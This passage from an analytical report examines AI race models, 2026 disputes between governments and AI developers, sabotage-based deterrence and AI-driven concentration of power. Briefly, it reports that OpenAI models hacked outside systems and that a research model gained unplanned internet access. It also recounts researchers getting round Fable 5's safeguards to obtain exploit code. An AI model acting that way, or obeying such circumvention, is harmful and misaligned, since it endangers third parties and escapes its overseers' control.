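| Between 5% and 20% a year | Race, or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% a year | Keep pace with safety |

So companies can restrain themselves without any government, for purely selfish reasons, but only when the danger to their own profits is large. At a disaster rate of 4% a year, both companies would race, even though the chance of disaster over ten years would be about 33%. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if companies also considered other people's losses.

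In the middle range, a threat can keep both companies from racing. Each develops AI no faster than safety work allows as long as the other does the same, but races forever if the other ever stops doing so. The threat is weaker if a company can hide its progress by keeping its best models in-house, because it can then build a lead before its rival can respond and keep that lead afterwards.

The greater the danger, the longer the companies can take to discover each other's progress without the arrangement failing. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, each company must discover the other's progress within about eight months if the disaster rate is 6%, but can take more than three years if the disaster rate is 10%. Evaluators who work inside the companies and report what they find could speed up this discovery.

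Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in their 2016 model that information about rivals could make a race more dangerous. Teams in that model choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Information makes restraint easier when companies can respond to each other, because they can also use it to punish a rival for speeding up.

The model covers two companies and treats the speed of safety research as given. Its results are also less encouraging if safety has already fallen far behind. Waiting for safety to catch up would then take so long and be so risky that a leader would rather keep racing and hold its lead.

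### Putting numbers on a race between three developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development during a "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper, three developers divide their chips among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5%, and each developer chooses how much goes to capability research.

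A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize. A head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and one that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time.

| | Share of chips for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
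| They race, but each counts all the danger its speed adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but being first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the same share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The race is so fast because of what a developer demands in return for waiting. Under a common rule, one more month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total danger, added up over the whole takeoff, by 0.25 percentage points. That just makes up for receiving the profits a month later. With N racing developers, the reduction has to be at least

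Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ is the advantage from each month of head start (0.075), and π is the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain (one half). For three developers this comes to 8.3 percentage points, 33 times as much as under the common rule. The first term, 0.75 points, reflects discounting and the fact that each developer ignores what its speed does to the others. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5.

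The risk of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher when developers race than under the common rule. It is harder to say how much of that gap comes from the contest to be first, because developers also ignore part of the danger they add, and the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the damage responds three times as strongly to the prize. The share attributed to the contest therefore depends on which cause is removed first. If being first stopped mattering, the risk would fall by 63 points, which is 91% of the gap. If each developer first began to count all the danger it adds, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

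The main inputs to these figures are assumptions about a scenario, so the figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half their chips into research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The race therefore lasts 18 months because of these assumptions. The model then estimates how far the developers would slow down under other arrangements.

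If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 69% of the gap when counted first and 20% when counted second, or 44% on average. If that chance is below about 12%, developers don't put half their chips into research, however strong the contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though these also cover futures without such a fast takeoff.

The common rule is also so extreme that it comes close to banning capability research. The takeoff ends within six years only because the supply of chips doubles every six months and is almost 3,000 times as large by then. If the rule could delay the takeoff by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

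A developer that holds back alone reduces the risk much less. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of its chips, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is about a quarter of the drop when the same cut binds all three.

### How people and language models race

All these results assume that developers calculate correctly and care only about expected gains. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company competing with the other's. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

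The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who was further ahead won 100 points, but could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

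The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The researchers then explored what influenced players' choices, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest influence was the rival's behavior. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

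The evidence for the "falling behind" in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and disappeared when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more unsafe play.

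The experiment gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to the next. It doesn't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every player had a rival. It also doesn't test the mechanism at the centre of the race models, because a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt competitors and everyone else.

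In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Most models behaved much more uniformly than people did. In games with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

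These rates may be a poor measure of how the models weigh safety against speed. Pham and colleagues examined an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in more depth. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of the race.

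### What developers did in 2026

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 fits the models in one respect, because many people in the industry wanted every company to slow down but hardly anyone wanted to do it alone. In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. By September, 1,386 employees had signed it. Many of them own shares that would lose value if their employer fell behind, but a slowdown that bound every company would threaten those shares less.

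In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei also called for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

OpenAI did stop some work on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

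These pauses are counterexamples to the claim that no developer can stop, but they probably delayed progress only slightly. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 7% in 11 days. The second pause also followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, which the company had a selfish reason to fix. Neither pause shows that a developer would give up months of progress to reduce a danger that falls mostly on others.

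On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including the risk that they break into other systems.
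2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

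Basu adds that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers might help with such failures, because they require that someone other than the managers in a hurry hear about problems. Much depends on whether a board committee would delay a profitable release, and the accord does not punish a committee that refuses to.

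In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. It could still make the race safer if audits pushed developers to do more safety research. If every developer put 25% of its chips into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Developers would undo part of the benefit by putting all their other chips into capability research. The same safety effort combined with a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4.1%.

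The auditors could also solve the problem of hidden progress, but the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. An auditor who reports only to one company's board does not reassure that company's rivals, so the accord does little to support the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further, proposing a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Like Gan's common rule, the waiting period would slow every developer that reached that point. The evaluators inside the companies would make secret progress harder.

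Axios reported that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Other critics of government intervention had already warned that it could mainly protect established companies and their rents. The charge is plausible, because the companies asking for rules have the most to protect. In the race models, however, they also have a motive that does not depend on shutting out competitors, because a developer that fears a catastrophe gains when a rule slows its rivals along with itself.

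The two motives would lead to different rules. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic, so they favour established companies unless the law exempts small ones. A waiting period that applied only to the strongest models would instead help the companies that are behind. A 90-day wait would let developers of open-weight models make up as much as half of their six-month lag. Amodei's plan contains both kinds of rule, so its effect on competition would depend on which companies each rule covers.

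### Fewer developers, more power

If competition makes AI more dangerous, one answer is to have less of it. In Gan's model, the number of developers makes a large difference:

| Developers | Share of chips for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A single developer would have nobody to race, so by the same formula it would choose the pace of the common rule, 69 months, with a 5.8% chance of catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation makes people better off in some circumstances. Dziuda has suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

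But a single developer could keep most of what employers save on wages by using AI, and it would decide what everyone may use AI for. Its staff would also lose leverage. OpenAI's employees could have left for Microsoft in 2023, but engineers who objected to a monopolist's plans would have no comparable job to go to. And the developer would move carefully only to protect its own profits, so it would have no reason to give up power once the dangerous period was over.

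Reducing the number of developers might not make AI safer if more than one remains. In Polborn's model, going from five developers to two increases recklessness when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. An American monopolist would still have foreign competitors, whose governments may not want them to slow down.

A common rule could slow the race while leaving several developers in business. But an enforcer able to inspect every developer's chips and stop them from training models would also have a great deal of power. If the companies enforced the rule themselves, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back a product, which antitrust law usually forbids. Gan suggests that regulators could treat agreements about research pace and safety differently from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

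In theory, openness would address both problems. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Power over AI would also be less concentrated. In practice, developers would withhold or delay some research, and what they published would also reach foreign rivals and criminals. Companies would also have less reason to fund discoveries they could not profit from, an effect the model does not include.

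The chance of catastrophe depends on the size of the prize as well as the number of competitors. With three developers, the chance is 75% if the prize makes up half of what they stand to gain, and 49% if it makes up a quarter. If it makes up three quarters, they put 95% of their chips into research and the chance rises to 81%. So two or more developers race harder if they expect the winner to end up with a monopoly.

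## Why governments want control of AI

A government can make a rule that slows all of its country's developers at once, which no developer can do alone. But governments may not want to slow anyone down, because they want AI for their armies and budgets and worry about what other countries will do with it.

### Four motives

The first motive is military and intelligence advantage. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a million foreign phone calls a day and has 2,000 analysts, each of whom can review 50. Together they can review a tenth of the calls. With enough chips, AI could translate and assess all of them.

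Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect much larger effects from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might locate every nuclear submarine, or destroy a country's critical infrastructure in one cyberattack. It would also speed up all later weapons research, so a small lead could grow. Armies need weapons that obey, so they have reason to support work on operator alignment, but they have little reason to want public reports on a model's faults.

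A state can also stay ahead by holding others back. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Models are harder to control than chips because a thief needs to copy a model only once. A state that wants to deny AI to rivals therefore has reason to keep models tightly secured and limit the number of people who use them.

Governments that want revenue and economic growth have reason to develop AI quickly and sell it widely. One extra percentage point of growth would add about $330 billion to American income. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of that income, so federal revenue would rise by $56 billion. This motive can conflict with the aim of keeping AI technology from rivals. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia sell a less powerful chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue, which would bring the government $150 million for every $1 billion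 of chips sold there.

The fourth motive, preventing trouble at home, covers two fears. One is that a model will help criminals, for example to break into hospitals, which is a reason to require tests. The other is that the company running a model will become powerful enough to ignore the law, even if the model is perfectly safe. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is less likely than a state project to become that powerful, because the company's government starts with far more force and can take it over. That gives a government a reason to act early, while it is still stronger than the company.

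| Motive | Safety rules | Speed | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence advantage | For reliability and secrecy | Strongly in favour | In favour |
| Denying AI to rivals | Against theft and leaks | Mixed, since slowing others also keeps a lead | Strongly in favour |
| Revenue and growth | Where accidents would put off customers | Strongly in favour | Against |
| Preventing harm at home | Strongly in favour | Against | For the most dangerous abilities |
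| Preventing a rival centre of power | Useful as a means of control | Against, if the company is private | In favour, for the state |

### What each side can withhold

Most governments that want frontier AI have to bargain with the companies that build it. Governments can pass laws, cancel contracts, forbid exports and, as a last resort, use force. The companies have the models, the computing capacity to run them and skilled engineers.

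A government and an AI developer can each demand more of the other when they have better alternatives. Suppose a model is worth $300 million a year to a defence ministry, and a rival's model at the same price is worth $250 million. The developer can win concessions worth at most $50 million by threatening to leave. If no other model is good enough, it can win up to $300 million. Competition between developers therefore makes it harder for them to insist on limits that a government dislikes.

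Force also has limits, because engineers can resign after soldiers seize the servers. If open-weight models are six months behind the frontier, a seized model that nobody improved would lose its lead over them in about six months. This protection against seizure weakens as AI does more of the engineers' work.

A government can also become so dependent on an AI developer that it cannot let the company fail. If a tax office, an air force and half a country's hospitals ran on one company's models, and the company could not pay for its chips, the government would probably rescue it, as governments rescued large banks in 2008. Owners who expect a rescue take bigger risks. For example, an investment with equal chances of gaining $100 billion and losing $120 billion has an expected loss of $10 billion. If the state will cover any loss beyond $40 billion, the owners have an expected gain of $30 billion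 and taxpayers have an expected loss of $40 billion.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee borrowing for AI infrastructure, then said OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee. David Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other developers would replace one that failed. His argument is good as long as there are several developers and their customers can switch quickly. A rescue could increase the state's control, because the government could demand shares in return. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in exchange for subsidies it had mostly promised already.

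### Anthropic against the Defense Department

The first of the American disputes of 2026 is the best documented, because Anthropic sued. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

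Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which is a worry about operator alignment. His objection to mass surveillance was partly about social alignment. AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee, so a lawful use could still do great harm.

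On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Both made sense as bargaining because each gave Anthropic more reason to agree.

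Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the letter that followed covered only Claude's use in defence contracts.

Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year. The threat to its other business was larger. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude and announced a deal with OpenAI on the day of the ban, but it could not switch immediately. It allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying the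 model at nominal cost during the transition.

Two courts, applying different laws, then reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She found that the department was free to choose another supplier but had no basis for the wider penalties.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate ban by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks was enough, whatever the motive. On that reading, the government could also exclude a software company because it can send updates or cut off customers who do not pay. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request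 was still pending in November.

The government has its own safety argument, which is that an army cannot plan around a tool if the supplier may change what it does. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the California decision gives too little weight to this uncertainty. The government also has a democratic argument, since it was elected and Anthropic was not. Both arguments justify buying from someone else, but neither explains why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military, since that would not make any weapon more reliable. That part of the ban makes more sense as a warning to other developers.

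### Voluntary testing and a compulsory shutdown

In June the government turned to unreleased AI models. A May draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

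The order he signed on 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out this process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
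4. The government helps to choose those partners.

The order explicitly does not create any licensing requirement. A month's warning could let banks and hospitals fix weaknesses before criminals had the model. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting government systems, and the warning could also give it a month with a hacking tool that few others have. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how agencies use the models but leaves the details to officials.

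Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one Anthropic model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners with fewer. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its paper *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

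The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, criminals could still get most of what the shutdown blocked by using other models. This account comes from an interested party, however, and the government did not publish its letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes.

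The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government evaluators significant computing capacity and earlier access to important new models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which 9to5Mac quotes, also mentions an agreement to work on protocols for future releases.

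So the government obtained a modest safety improvement and lasting influence over a developer. Officials may have wanted only the safety improvement. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence.

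On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, before anyone had ordered it to. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a launch to about 20 partners, with the government approving each customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, and added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

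A limited release gives testers time to find faults while few people can exploit them. It also lets officials influence which companies get the best tools first. An approved bank could use GPT-5.6 for weeks before its competitors, even if it was no safer than they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their models abroad.

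Officials presented the finished testing framework to a few large AI companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes it based on reports and unnamed sources. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. During the review, a developer would keep the model in a secure environment and restrict its employees' access.

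Restricting employees' use of models would improve safety, because developers can otherwise use dangerous models in-house while outsiders are still testing them. Secrecy may also make it harder for attackers to learn what the tests miss. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies that were not at the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the rules.

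The framework also left out open-weight models, although officials were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Small developers that publish their models therefore avoid the delay, but customers may prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed. The exemption includes Chinese open-weight models that worry U.S. officials.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the rules (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release them. The White House Accord, signed in September, was also voluntary, but its terms were public.

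The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. It argues that after June, a company that declines a voluntary review does so knowing that the government forced a rival to withdraw its best model within days of release.

### China, and countries without frontier developers

The Chinese state has stronger formal powers over its developers. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their models must respect "core socialist values", so the same review covers both safety and political rules. A 2017 law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. In 2021, a state-backed body took a 1% stake in an important ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board.

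Chinese companies know that they can be punished for defying the government. In November 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public. A Chinese AI developer has little prospect of criticising its government, suing it and winning in one court, as Anthropic did.

Yet Beijing also depends on its developers, because it wants growth and a local alternative to American AI, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have the engineers. Neither the state nor the companies can easily replace the advanced chips that Washington restricts. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the chip ban rather than money. Beijing has nevertheless discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips they could still get, accepting somewhat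 slower AI development to depend less on the United States.

China's control over its AI developers has not given it exclusive access to their models. The developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which spreads their technology abroad. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it if relations with Beijing worsen, though they may not get the next version.

Countries without a frontier developer have fewer choices, and the Fable shutdown showed how exposed they are. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before its release, but British users still lost access when the US government sent its letter. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the new framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

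Some of these countries control something else scarce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has the factories that use them. The United Arab Emirates offers money, land and energy for data centres. The European Union can set conditions for selling to its 450 million people, though a developer can respond by releasing its models there later. A poorer country with none of these can use open-weight models that are some months behind the latest ones. Those models may be good enough to run a tax office, but perhaps not to defend it against an attacker with the latest model.

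### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears another's AI could also threaten to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that races to superintelligence either loses control of it, which puts everyone in danger, or keeps control and can dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, for example by secretly corrupting the AI's training or attacking its data centres. A government that expects this will not try for a monopoly.

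Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists and needs careful management. They recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to know what happens inside them. Countries would also cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, while continuing to compete in weapons and industry.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a government depends heavily on how likely the sabotage is to work. In an invented example, a project costs $1 trillion and would be worth $10 trillion if it succeeded. Rivals have an 80% chance of detecting it and, if they do, a 70% chance of stopping it. The project then succeeds 44% of the time and is worth $4.4 trillion on average, so the government goes ahead. To deter it, rivals would have to stop the project more than 90% of the time. If they get a separate chance to detect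 and stop it at each of three stages, its chance of success falls to about 9%, and the government is deterred.

Nuclear deterrence needs less certainty than deterrence by sabotage, because nuclear retaliation would destroy what an attacker already has, while sabotage mainly takes away what a state hopes to gain. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear comparison in 2025, partly because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on preventive attacks that could start a war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work", doubted that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or reliably stop it.

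They also pointed to the lack of a clear line that would justify an attack. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks between March and October 2026, but at no point was that rise an obvious reason to bomb a data centre. Hendrycks has replied that deterrence can work despite some ambiguity, and that states could object specifically to AI research that runs without people. That line is clearer, but foreign spies may struggle to tell whether a laboratory has crossed it.

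Even a successful threat would have mixed effects on the concentration of power. It could prevent one state from dominating the rest, but only a few states could make it credibly, and they would then decide how far everyone else could develop AI.

### National and international projects

A government could build AGI itself instead of bargaining with developers. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters hope such a programme would move faster and guard its secrets better than several competing companies.

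Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $130 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend in the future. A national AI project would therefore probably have to take over or combine existing companies, because they already have the chips and engineers it would need. It would end the race between American companies, but a rival country might respond by speeding up its own work or attacking. It would also give whoever ran the government a model that no competing developer could match.

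Forethought accepts government leadership but wants several democracies to share it. It argues that if AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the first project to get there could become a world government in practice, because it would control both the systems and their successors. Forethought prefers a state project to a company because company boards were never designed to govern political power. It wants several states involved rather than one so that the others can resist if a member turns authoritarian.

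In the proposal, each member would have a fixed number of votes, with more for large countries. The number would be fixed because, if votes followed population, a member could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, so that members could negotiate a permanent one when they knew more. Non-member countries would receive major benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty.

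Forethought presents these ideas as tentative. One problem is that the project's promises to outsiders matter most if it succeeds, which is also when outsiders could do least to enforce them. China would have little reason to trust a coalition that excluded it from control of superintelligence, and might sabotage the project rather than wait. Including China would reduce that risk, but Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power. It also doubts that the US would give up enough power for a fully global project.

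Chip suppliers could help enforce such promises. Forethought notes that other countries might restrict essential semiconductor components to get access to the leading country's models. The Netherlands could do this to an American project today. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be better protected from that pressure, so outsiders would lose one of their few ways to hold it to its promises.

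## What happens when states and firms no longer depend on workers

Governments also make promises to their citizens, such as free schools, pensions and fair trials. Citizens can hold a government to those promises partly because it needs their work and their taxes. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine, argues that powerful organisations will lose their reasons to look after people once AI earns their money. Drago and Laine base this argument on a comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing their people's work.

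### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies treat ordinary people well now because people bring in taxes and profits, and can vote out those in power or revolt.

A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a financial reason to build schools and roads and to run honest courts. Companies that compete for staff have a similar reason to be generous. Technology firms in Silicon Valley, for example, have offered stock options, free meals and a laundry service to keep engineers who might otherwise leave for a competitor.

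In the essays' argument, AI undoes this in five steps:

1. AI does most work more cheaply than people, so companies stop hiring and wages bring in little tax.
2. Governments live on taxes from AI companies and from the businesses that use their models.
3. Spending on people stops paying for itself, because a better-educated citizen no longer earns or produces much more.
4. People without earnings lose leverage, and they have little money to back a party or a cause.
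5. Governments use AI to spot unrest early and suppress it, so revolt stops being a credible threat.

A common reply is that customers will always want people for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well prefer human teachers, but somebody needs a reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply that large a share of a rich country's budget, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

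*The Intelligence Curse* treats the outcome as uncertain, because cultures and institutions change slowly and can resist. But a government that resists may fall behind others that spend the same money on AI. The essays also compare AI to ancient weapons. Bronze was effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. If only a few organisations can afford the best AI, it would concentrate power as bronze did.

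### Why rulers share money and power

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, describes a rich elite that runs the state and a poorer majority that can sometimes organise a revolt, for example during a depression. The elite can use force, pay people off or give them the vote. Paying them off may not work, because everybody knows the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. The vote is a more believable concession because it gives the majority lasting power over taxes. On this account, elites conceded democracy because people could otherwise have taken more.

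In the simplest version of their model, revolt is worthwhile for the majority if

θ > μ

where θ is the elite's share of national income and μ is the share that a revolution would destroy. The majority has 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ afterwards. If a revolt succeeds only with probability p, and failure leaves the rebels with nothing, the condition becomes

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

Suppose a revolution would destroy 30% of income. With invented figures for the rest, AI changes the calculation like this:

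| | Majority's share of income | Chance that revolt succeeds | Expected share after revolt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 55% | 60% | 42% | No revolt |
| AI replaces wages | 10% | 60% | 42% | The elite must give up 32% of national income to prevent one |
| AI also protects the elite | 10% | 5% | 3.5% | No revolt, and no need to give up anything |

Losing their wages would make people more dangerous to the elite, because they would have less to lose. The elite could safely ignore them only if it could also defeat them. If a country automated its offices well before its police, the elite might therefore make large concessions for a time, and people could use that time to secure rights that are hard to take back.

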